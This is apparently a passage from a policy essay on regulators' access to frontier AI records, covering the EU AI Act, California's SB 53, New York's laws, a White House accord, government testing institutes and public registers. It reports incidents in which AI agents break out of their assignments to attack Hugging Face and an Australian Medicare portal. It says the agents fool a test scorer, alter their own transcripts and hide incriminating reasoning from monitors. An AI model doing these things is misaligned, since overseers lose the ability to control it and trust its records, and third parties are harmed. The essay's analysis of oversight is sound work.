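The Commission may not be entitled to all the information it wants about those incidents. The Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and lawyers told Euronews that this exemption covers the incidents. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

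The Act's text partly supports each side. Developers of systemic-risk models must address risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use, a requirement that would mean little if everything before release were exempt. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, though that phrase fits a planned trial better than a model's escape. The Commission's reading fits the Act's purpose better, since a model can attack a European company without ever being on sale in Europe. But if a court sided with the lawyers, developers could refuse to hand over the logs of their most dangerous tests, and the EU would have to amend the Act to get them.

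### Knowing what to ask for

Even a clear right to records only helps if the AI Office requests the ones it needs. For example, the developer that ran its safeguard test five times reported only the best run, which had a 98% block rate. If the AI Office requests "the results of the safeguard test", the developer can send every prompt and reply from that run and argue that it has answered in full. The AI Office would do better to request the records of every run between two dates, including abandoned ones, and the computing cluster's own list of jobs to check them against.

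An official has to suspect that there were other runs to write the second request, and public records can give them reason to. OpenAI's card for Astra disclosed that the model was less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, and two months later the Commission was asking about models that are harder to monitor. If companies published less, the AI Office would probably ask worse questions.

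Regulators that rely on public reports can miss harms that attract little press. A chatbot that gives worse advice to some groups of people, for example, will make fewer headlines than one that hacks a company. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, warned that enforcement "should not be headline-driven" and should also cover risks to fundamental rights (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*).

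The AI Office has also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on the models, according to Mätzler. In the invented staff trial, the programmer who noticed that nobody reviewed changes on Friday afternoons could tell the AI Office which logs to request. The scientific panel can ask the Commission to send a request on its behalf.

### Having people who can read the answer

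The AI Office had more than 140 staff before its powers took effect. Just over 40 worked in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

Forty officials can read the written replies of 30 companies. If each reply ran to 500 pages, each official would have 375 pages to read, perhaps two weeks' work. But the whole unit would need more than a year and a half to read raw evidence such as the 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face attack, so officials would have to sample the transcripts or use AI to search them, as the outside investigators did.

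The Commission can get help from its scientific panel, and it appointed 60 experts to the panel in June, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Most of them work in academia, so they can advise on a difficult question but are unlikely to spend months examining a developer's systems. The Code also requires signatories to have outside evaluators test their riskiest models, which gives officials a second opinion. But qualified evaluators are scarce, and a signatory that can't find one can claim an exemption.

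In an open letter that Uuk also summarises, Pour Demain and other groups point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They urge the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, starting with computing use and test results. Those are good places to start because officials could check them against records from outside the safety team, such as a cloud provider's bills. A dozen specialists checking these claims for a few models each year would probably find more than a much larger staff reading every company's paperwork.

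## What American law and voluntary agreements give to government

No American AI law lets a regulator demand a frontier developer's records and test its models, as the European Commission can. California requires developers to publish some documents and send a few others to the state. Federal agencies mostly rely on voluntary agreements with companies.

### Three destinations for a Californian record

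The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This threshold is ten times the one for Europe's strictest rules. The bill puts most of the duties on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

| Record | Who must produce it | When | Where it goes |
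|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework, describing how the company manages catastrophic risk | Large developers | Yearly review; changes published within 30 days, with reasons | The public |
| Transparency report on a model | All frontier developers; large ones add summaries of their risk assessments | By the day of release | The public |
| Summary of risks from the company's own use of its models | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
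| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery | The same office, in confidence |
| Text removed from published documents | Any developer that redacts | Kept for five years | Stays with the company |
| Test logs and full risk assessments | No specific duty to keep them | – | Stay with the company |

A smaller developer's transparency report can be very short. It must give the company's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and state how far outside evaluators took part. It can put all this in a system card. The Act doesn't specify how detailed a summary must be, so the developer that ran its safeguard test five times could report the 98%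 and leave out the number of runs.

The framework has more legal force. A large developer must comply with its own framework, and the state's Attorney General can sue if it doesn't. If a company writes in its framework that an outside assessor will test every new model for biological risks, that voluntary practice becomes a legal duty. The company can still drop the promise if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The drawback is that a company's lawyers may prefer a promise of "appropriate testing", because it would be hard to show that the company had broken it.

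### Summaries about models the public never sees

The transparency report is due when a developer makes a model available to a third party for use. No report is required for a model that only employees use, or one that the company shares only so that outsiders can evaluate it. Europe's Model Report has the same gap.

California partly fills this gap with the summaries of risks from internal use. These should cover, for example, the risk that a model working inside the company evades its monitors. A large developer's framework also has to describe how the company assesses such risks, so it can't lawfully avoid writing summaries by ignoring the subject.

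It is unclear what the state will do with the summaries. The Office of Emergency Services coordinates California's response to wildfires and earthquakes, and its usual work is very different from reading arguments about AI monitoring. The Act requires the office to review incident reports from developers, but only to receive and protect the summaries. It also lets the office pass incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but doesn't mention the summaries there. The Attorney General, who alone can sue for a penalty, might therefore never see the summaries, which are the only regular documents about unreleased models.

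Nobody else can request the summaries either, because the Act exempts them, along with incident reports and reports from employees, from the California Public Records Act, which normally lets anyone request a state agency's documents. The Legislature said disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold a description of an unrepaired flaw, but a weaker one for permanently withholding a two-year-old summary of a flaw the company has fixed.

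From 2027 the office must produce an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. So few companies train models of this size that the report may have to be vague to keep them anonymous. If the office received only two incident reports in a year, almost any useful detail would identify the company to people in the industry.

### Redactions the company has to explain

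A developer may remove material from its published documents to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must then describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reason for the removal allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

This is better than an unexplained blacked-out passage. A reader who learns that a company removed "the failure rate of a monitor, for cybersecurity reasons" at least knows that a failure rate exists. However, the company decides what to remove and writes the explanation. The Act doesn't require anyone independent to compare the redacted and unredacted versions, as the author of a redaction summary would.

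The duty to keep the original helps mainly in a lawsuit, where the Attorney General could ask a court to order the company to produce it. The duty covers the redacted text but not the evidence behind it. If a developer published the sentence "Of 2,000 harmful requests, 40 got through" with the 40 blacked out, it would have to keep the number for five years. But this rule wouldn't make it keep the 2,000 replies, and without them nobody could check the number.

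### When an incident is serious enough to report

SB 53 requires reports only of critical safety incidents, which it defines in four ways. The table compares them with the Hugging Face break-in.

| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | The Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without authority, and death or injury results | No reported death or injury |
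| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No reported deaths, or damage on the scale of $1 billion |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or injury results | OpenAI lost control of its agents, but with no reported death or injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour | Arguable |

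Goyal and colleagues write that the break-in did not trigger mandatory reporting because the definition of a reportable incident is narrow and centres on death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. Their reading is clearly right for the first three kinds of incident.

The fourth is less certain than their summary suggests. The Act excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deception, and OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, not whether they would deceive OpenAI. The agents also tried to fool their test's scorer and altered some of their own transcripts. OpenAI could answer that misleading a scorer isn't the same as subverting its monitoring, and that an attack on one company's servers doesn't show a greater risk of fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage. A court might accept that, but if it didn't, OpenAI's report would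 have been due by 4 August, 15 days after it learned that its agents were responsible.

A definition that leaves room for this argument is a problem because the developer applies it first, and in private. Members of the public can also report incidents, but only those they know about. When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the deadline is shorter, and the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

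Even a report filed on time could contain very little. The state's form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company's internal use of a model was involved. An official who wanted the agents' transcripts would have to ask for them, and the Act gives the office no specific power to make the company hand them over.

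If the threshold were lowered so that developers had to report every attempt by an agent to get around a restriction, a small office could receive thousands of trivial reports. It might be better to require a report only when a model reaches a system outside the company without permission. That rule would have covered the Hugging Face attack without requiring anyone to estimate the risk of a catastrophe.

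### Small fines, and an audit that disappeared from the bill

The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the Act in a database of AI laws, shows that this penalty applies only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer that hides a critical safety incident breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under the Act. A company at the $500 million revenue threshold for large developers takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than a day's revenue for any company subject to it. By contrast, the European Commission's maximum fine grows with a company's turnover.

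Bad publicity may deter companies more than the fine. Few would want to be the first company California sues under the Act's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But a developer has a defence if its statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. To show that the 98% was misleading, the Attorney General would need to know about the four unfavourable runs, and would probably learn of them only from an employee.

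An auditor could have looked for such runs. According to a 2025 California Assembly committee analysis, an earlier draft required annual third-party audits of whether developers were following their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The enacted version doesn't require audits. Large developers must instead describe their approach to using third parties and disclose how much those parties were involved, so a developer that used none might be able to comply by saying so.

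Two other Californian bills dealt with outside assessment, but neither was law when SB 53 took effect in January 2026. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the Attorney General approve private bodies to certify AI systems, and given developers of certified systems some protection from lawsuits. This would give companies a reason to seek an assessment, though a certifier that depends on their business might be tempted to assess them leniently. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and let the public report misconduct by them. It would help customers learn who their auditor is, but would not by itself make a frontier developer hire one.

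Federal rules and contracts can also displace parts of SB 53. The Office of Emergency Services can accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict, even if the reports never go to California. The Act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. Depending on what those contracts contain, a clause that California officials have never seen might deny them access to a record.

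### New York's shorter deadline

New York's RAISE Act addresses many of the same subjects as California's SB 53. The legislature passed a stricter version in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. Under the terms her office announced, large developers must publish information about their safety protocols and report incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred.

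| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | Due January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining that one occurred |
| Who handles oversight | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

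The original New York bill had penalties ten times as high as the final version's. A company that takes three weeks to determine that an incident has occurred could still meet New York's 72-hour limit, which is nominally much shorter than California's 15 days. The choice of office may matter more than the deadline. New York's financial regulator supervises banks and insurers, so its staff are used to reading companies' accounts of their own risks sceptically, but a new AI office will still need people who understand models.

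### The White House accord

In Washington, the administration chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the signatories. The accord, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), commits each company to four layers of controls:

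1. Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and unintended access to technical systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
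4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the staff and the auditors, and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

The accord set no dates, but in early December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates.

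| Deadline | Commitment | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's power to stop anything |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, what they may see and when they must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | When the controls have to work |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | How demanding the standards must be |
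| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent directors meet and check whether the company has kept to the accord | Whether anyone outside learns the result |

The auditor's findings go to the company's board. Neither the accord's four layers nor the December deadlines require the company to give a government agency a copy, so officials who want one will have to ask. Reporting to the board could still be useful, since executives have a harder time misleading a board committee that hears directly from an auditor, but it does almost nothing to help the government that arranged it.

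The schedule is also awkward, because the companies are to hire auditors by the end of December, a month before the audit standards are due. The board committee may meet before the auditor has tested anything. If an auditor helps write the standards during that month, it will later be judging its own work.

"Operating as intended" is a modest test in any case. If a company intends its monitor to catch 70% of attacks and it does, the auditor can report success. The accord lets the company decide whether 70% is enough.

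Companies face no penalty for breaking the commitments. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The deadlines are also worded cautiously. The White House said each company "will aim to have" its board committee meet by the end of January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

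### The case for self-policing and the case against it

Trump compared the accord to a constitution and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued that trust and innovation don't conflict, because companies earn trust through safety. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg stressed that the public needs to be confident that the technology works as intended (Open Magazine, 2026, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*).

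These are mostly statements of goodwill, but the accord has a stronger practical case. It came about eleven weeks after the Hugging Face attack and asks for outside auditors by the end of 2026, while California's abandoned audit requirement would not have started until 2030. There are no settled standards yet for auditing a frontier developer, and a law written now might lock in bad ones for years. The accord acknowledges that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law.

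Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start". The most specific criticism comes from Avani Desai, who runs the cybersecurity assessment company Schellman and objects in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) that the accord doesn't define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might give a team four months with its training records, and the other might pay a firm that helped design its controls to spend a week confirming that they exist.

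Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their commercial relationships before work begins, and independent review of their methods. Schellman sells accredited AI audits, so it would probably gain from such rules. But the criticism is right, and it affects a decision that companies are making this month. OpenAI has already presented its embedded assessments as meeting its commitments under the accord, although METR's assessment covers a single training run. The accord's published wording doesn't seem to give anyone the authority to tell OpenAI that this isn't enough.

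She also warns that audits could become too expensive for smaller developers. That is a reason to scale audits to the risk, but a weak argument for leaving the six signatories, which include some of the richest companies in the world, without a common standard.

California's SB 53 could give the accord some legal force. It requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they approach outside assessment and industry best practice. A signatory covered by the Act could commit in its framework to having an independent auditor test its controls every year, and the Attorney General could then sue if no audit took place. No company has to make that commitment in its framework, but declining to do so would raise the question of how seriously it took its promise under the accord.

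### Testing by the American and British institutes

The federal government can also examine models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests them under agreements with developers. It began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden and signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in 2024. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

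CAISI can test models before and after their release. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), developers may also supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. This gives CAISI an advantage over the public, who can't get such versions. If CAISI asks a version with safeguards and a version without them how to make a nerve agent, and only the second answers, it learns that the model can give the instructions and that only the safeguards stop it from doing so.

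Government testers have other resources that private assessors lack. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that no private company can match the government's access to classified intelligence and secure computing, or its expertise in defending against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The argument is convincing for tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon, because an outside assessor may not be allowed to know the correct answers.

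However, testing a model can't show how many unfavourable runs the developer discarded or whether managers ignored a warning. The agreements are also voluntary, and their purposes can change with the government. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the earlier deals with OpenAI and Anthropic "have been renegotiated" to reflect the Commerce secretary's directives and the president's AI action plan. That spring a new director of CAISI, a former Anthropic employee, was reportedly pushed out after four days. Developers and officials may find it hard to plan around an institute whose leadership and aims can change this quickly.

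Britain's AI Security Institute works in much the same way. It tests models with the developers' cooperation, but it isn't a regulator and doesn't certify models as safe. Neither institute can block a release under these arrangements. They can tell a developer what they found and recommend changes, but the developer decides whether to act on them.

Both institutes can publish results, but a developer's cooperation affects when and how much. In late 2024 they jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published their findings after the models were available. Developers published some of the British institute's later results in their own documents. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, for example, includes the exercise in which the model attacked targets outside its assignment.

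CAISI has also published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, which it could get without a confidentiality agreement because anyone can download them. A tester with a confidential early copy of an American model risks more by publishing an unwelcome result, because the company could give it less access next time. That doesn't show that either institute has softened a finding. A simple safeguard would be for each to publish a list of the models it has tested, with dates and the kind of access it had, even when the results must stay secret.

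### A review process with private rules

The administration has also made the rules themselves confidential. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that provides for classified benchmarks for AI models, according to the summary in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*. A voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before launch supports the order. Officials met Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others on 4 August to discuss the framework, but had no plan to publish its details, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026).

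*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers objected. A company that wasn't at the meeting can't easily prepare for a review without knowing what the reviewers look for. A month later, a group of advocacy organisations argued that the framework must be public and asked Trump to release it. Their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), describes a confidential process that gives the federal government priority access.

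Some of the secrecy is necessary, since publishing a test on biological weapons could help someone build such a weapon. But the administration could keep the questions classified and still publish which models the review covers, how long it takes, who sees the results and what happens when a model does badly. These details wouldn't help an attacker. Without these details, a member of Congress can learn that the government has reviewed a model, but not whether the model could have failed.

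## What customers, researchers and the public need, and how much should be published

Most people with a stake in AI will never take part in a confidential review, but they still have to make decisions, usually with little time and no right to ask for more information. The table lists a record that would help each group, and the form and timing that would make it usable.

| Who decides | Decision | Record | Form | Timing |
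|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business customer | Whether to deploy a model | An outside assessor's findings on that version, with its known failures | A couple of pages that state the limits of the assessment | Before signing, and whenever the model changes |
| Researcher | Whether a claim holds | Every result, with the questions, settings and marks | Files a computer can read, or supervised access to them | With the claim, and for as long as people cite it |
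| Affected person | Whether to seek redress | What the system did in her case, and who is responsible | A short notice in plain language, with a contact | Promptly, and well before any deadline for complaints |
| Voter or journalist | Whether the rules are adequate | Counts of systems, incidents, inspections and penalties | The same measures for every company | On fixed dates, and before a vote on the law |

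The documents companies publish now don't meet these needs very well, according to people who try to use them on the public's behalf. For *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?* (2023), Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova interviewed 19 people who worked on AI policy in law or civil society, most of them American, and had them read documents such as model cards. The interviewees valued the documents but thought that companies wrote them mainly for their own purposes and put affected people second. One complained that model cards concentrate on accuracy, and said "a more accurate Big Brother isn't safer or better". Others suspected that companies document their most presentable models and leave out the ones that most need scrutiny.

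The study collected opinions and didn't measure what anyone did with the documents. The researchers did the work at Microsoft. Some people refused to take part because a technology company was paying for it, so the sample may be missing the harshest critics.

### How far customers can share an audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* argues that customers should be able to rely on shared, independent audits. Otherwise, every hospital that wants a model to draft discharge letters could end up investigating it separately, repeating the same work with less access than a good assessor gets. Shared audits would help organisations without AI specialists most. They would also give a hospital evidence that it had taken reasonable care if a patient later sued, which is useful while the law on what counts as reasonable care is unsettled. Insurers could use the same findings. Some now exclude harm from AI altogether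 because they can't estimate the risk.

The paper also predicts that careful developers will benefit from audits, because careless ones can currently make the same safety claims while spending less. This depends on buyers being able to tell a thorough audit from a superficial one, so the assurance level should be on the first page of the audit report.

A shared audit covers the model, but much of the hospital's risk comes from how it uses the model. No outside assessor will have tested it on this hospital's abbreviations or mix of patients. If the staff check 300 drafts and find no dangerous errors, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as 1% (at 95% confidence). At 200 letters a day, that would be two dangerous letters, so a doctor should keep reading every draft. The hospital's contract should also require the supplier to give notice before changing the model, because the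 audit and the staff's check apply only to the old version.

### What New York's hiring law gave job applicants

Unlike a hospital, which can refuse to buy the software, job applicants rarely choose the program that screens them. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was meant to help them through disclosure. An employer that uses certain automated tools in hiring or promotion must commission an independent bias audit every year, post a summary of it online and tell candidates about the tool.

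The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, so the women's rate divided by the men's is 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a discriminatory effect, but the city's law doesn't require a tool to reach that level. The law relies on applicants to read the results and avoid employers whose tools do badly.

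For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for these records on the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. An outsider can't tell whether the other employers broke the law, because it applies only if the tool's output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrides conclusions drawn from other factors. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one of them would have to publish anything. Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out that companies largely decide for themselves whether they meet that definition.

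An employer's website might also lack an audit because the employer doesn't use such a tool, is waiting for an auditor, or decided to keep a bad result private. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". An applicant who finds no audit can't tell whether the record exists, which is the first of the five questions.

The results that employers published looked very good. Gerchick and colleagues report that 96% of the ratios in the earlier study's audits were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but selective publication could produce the same figure. Suppose 80 of 100 employers have good results and 20 have poor ones. If 20% of the first group publish but only 3% of the second, then on average 16 good audits and 0.6 poor ones would appear. About 96% of the published audits would look good, even though a fifth of employers had poor results. Employers have a motive to withhold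 poor results because a discrimination case can cost much more than the maximum penalty for not complying, which Wright and colleagues calculate to be $547,500 a year.

Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find, 116 in 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The search took six researchers hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central list. Some employers posted each new audit at the same web address as the old one, so the earlier results were lost unless somebody had saved them.

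Missing data also made the audits less reliable. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, so the women's selection rate is 0.84 times the men's. If another 50 applicants didn't state their sex, but all were women and the tool selected 15 of them, the true ratio would be 0.76. Gerchick and colleagues allowed for people missing from the figures and found that the tools' ratios could often fall below 0.8.

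The auditors also had difficulties. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) reports that the city's rules largely let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Most employers rent their tools from vendors, so they and their auditors typically can't inspect the software or its training data.

Enforcement did little to make up for this. New York State's Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, reviewed the city's work in December 2025 and found it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city agency had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 possible problems at the same companies, according to a commercial compliance guide, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The law depended on complaints,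 and the guide counts two in two years. That low number doesn't show that applicants were satisfied, because they often didn't know that a tool had screened them, as DiNapoli's office noted in a newsletter that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted.

Even with better enforcement, the law would serve applicants badly. A rejected woman can't learn from a ratio of 0.84 whether the program misread her employment history. She needs the rejection to come with a notice that names the tool, lists the information it used about her and explains how to ask for a person to review the decision. The audits are more useful to researchers and regulators, who could compare hundreds of them if the city required employers to file them in one place.

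### The Medicare breach and who heard about it

An AI system can also affect organisations that never chose to use it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was working on a task about medical spending and had already failed to get non-public data from another government body. Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the agent retrieved both public and non-public files.

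Emails and text messages that the government later released to parliament show how the time was spent. The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Period | Length | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | OpenAI found the breach in a review of billions of past agent runs, and had documented it by 12 August |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI knew but had not told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
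| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | Services Australia had OpenAI's email, but the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator had not heard |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). He was right about the 29 days OpenAI took to report the breach after noticing it. The first 54 days were a different kind of failure, because OpenAI didn't yet know about the breach, though better monitoring might have caught it in June. The government was responsible for the last nine days. OpenAI had written to an inbox for security tips from the public, where nobody saw the message for almost 36 hours, although it could have telephoned the agency's head of security.

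The email itself was useful because it explained how the agent had made the server carry out its instructions and which kinds of files it had read, and offered supporting evidence. OpenAI also wrote that its review had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. Services Australia could check that statement against its own server logs, but almost 12 weeks had passed by then, and organisations often delete such logs after a few weeks or months. Patients, who had the most reason to care about the answer, could only wait for someone else to check.

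Incident reports under California's SB 53 go confidentially to a state office, so they wouldn't alert an organisation whose system an AI agent had entered. The agent's developer should also have to tell that organisation within a few days, through a named security contact, and make sure somebody has read the message. The first notice could be short, since Services Australia could close the security hole without knowing why the agent had misbehaved.

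### What researchers can learn from social media

A researcher who doubts a developer's claim needs the data behind it. Social media companies have been sharing data, or refusing to, for longer than AI developers have. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues trace social media companies' regular public reports back to 2010 in *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*. That year, Google began publishing figures on governments' requests to remove content. By 2021, 88 technology companies had published such reports. New voluntary reporting then declined steeply, and X, formerly Twitter, stopped updating its transparency site. Companies had chosen what to count and how, so their figures were hard to compare, and outsiders rarely had enough access to check them.

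The EU's Digital Services Act made reporting compulsory for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Nineteen platforms filed reports in the first round. X reported having more than 2,000 content moderators whose primary language was English, but at most two each for Dutch, Italian, Polish and several other languages. A journalist can use these figures immediately, but a researcher who wants to know whether X is slower to remove threats in Polish needs the posts themselves.

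Article 40 of the Act gives researchers two ways to get such data. Qualifying researchers can ask a platform for data that is already public on it, and researchers vetted by a national regulator can seek internal data to study systemic risks. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok had made applying for public data burdensome and often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. That December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The vetted route opened only at the end of October 2025, so these findings don't show how well it works.

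A platform can evidently offer an application form and still keep researchers out. But researchers had a legal right to platform data, and the Commission could enforce it. Researchers who study AI models have no equivalent right to a developer's test data, and a developer that turns them away risks only criticism.

A similar rule for AI could let a vetted researcher go into a secure room and examine the 2,000 requests behind the 98% safeguard result, without taking them away. The developer would also need to keep the tested model available, because once it retires the model, nobody can repeat the test to check the published score.

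Governments could also be more exact about what information they want. Bommasani and colleagues compared six major government policies with the 100 kinds of information in the Foundation Model Transparency Index and found that 57 of the 100 appeared in none of the policies.

### Registers for the public

To judge whether the rules are adequate, voters and journalists first need to know which systems are in use. They seldom need a model's test data. Several governments have set up public registers to list the systems in use. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) checked two German platforms against a published proposal for a national register.

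One of them, the Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten ("marketplace of AI opportunities"), lists AI systems in public administration. In May 2026 it described 115 active systems and 205 that were planned or being phased out. It has fields for data-protection impact assessments, which examine how a system could harm the people whose data it uses. Those fields were empty, without explanation, for every system the researchers analysed. Readers could comment on the platform as a whole, but not on individual entries. The researchers found no federal police systems listed, despite credible reports that German law enforcement uses AI.

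The other platform, Plattform Lernende Systeme, listed 1,305 projects but published nothing about their risks. It exists mainly to promote research and innovation, so it may be unfair to expect much more. Participation in both platforms is voluntary.

Peljto and colleagues examined what the registers contain, and didn't test whether anyone uses them. They cite more direct evidence from the Netherlands, where oversight authorities and campaign groups told the researcher Esther Nieuwenhuizen that the information was of limited use. Only 5% of entries included an assessment of effects on fundamental rights, and more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing. But she found that filling in an entry made civil servants consider whether a system had a legal basis and how they were managing its risks. A register can therefore improve how governments use AI even if few citizens open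 it, much as some chemical companies cut pollution before anyone had reacted to the figures.

That is a benefit, but it doesn't help a voter decide whether the police need tighter rules. A missing entry is ambiguous in the same way as a missing audit in New York. Peljto and colleagues repeat a simple remedy from an earlier survey of 34 European registers, which is to make agencies explain why information is missing. A statement such as "The police use two systems that we can't describe, for these reasons" would give a journalist something to investigate.

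### The case for publishing nearly everything

The records discussed so far are test results, notices and lists. Some people want developers to go further and publish almost all frontier AI research as it happens, including the code, the experiments and the written reasoning of the AI systems that do the work. Developers would still keep the model weights and some of the training data secret.

The most serious argument for publishing the training record is the risk of hidden loyalties. Whoever trains a widely used model could secretly train it to favour a company or a government in a crisis. Confidential reports to officials offer little protection if those officials want the loyalty there. If the training record were public, journalists, courts and foreign researchers could look for it. Giving access only to a few approved readers can't fully match this, because whoever approves them may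 also want the loyalty there.

Supporters of publication also expect more readers to find more mistakes. Most of the people best able to judge a safety case now work for the company that wrote it. If three auditors working independently each had a 30% chance of spotting a particular flaw, at least one would find it about 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³). If 100 outsiders, also working independently, each had only a 2% chance, at least one would find it about 87% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰).

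But that calculation assumes that 100 people read the document. If ten do, the chance falls to 18%. The evidence on readers isn't encouraging, since hardly anyone looked at the documentation of Britain's open energy model, and it took six people to find New York's audits. Frontier AI research would attract more attention than either, and outsiders could use AI to search it. A single reader drew attention to the hidden safeguard in Anthropic's 319-page card. The argument is therefore plausible for famous models and dramatic dangers, but weaker for the dull records that might reveal a missing test run.

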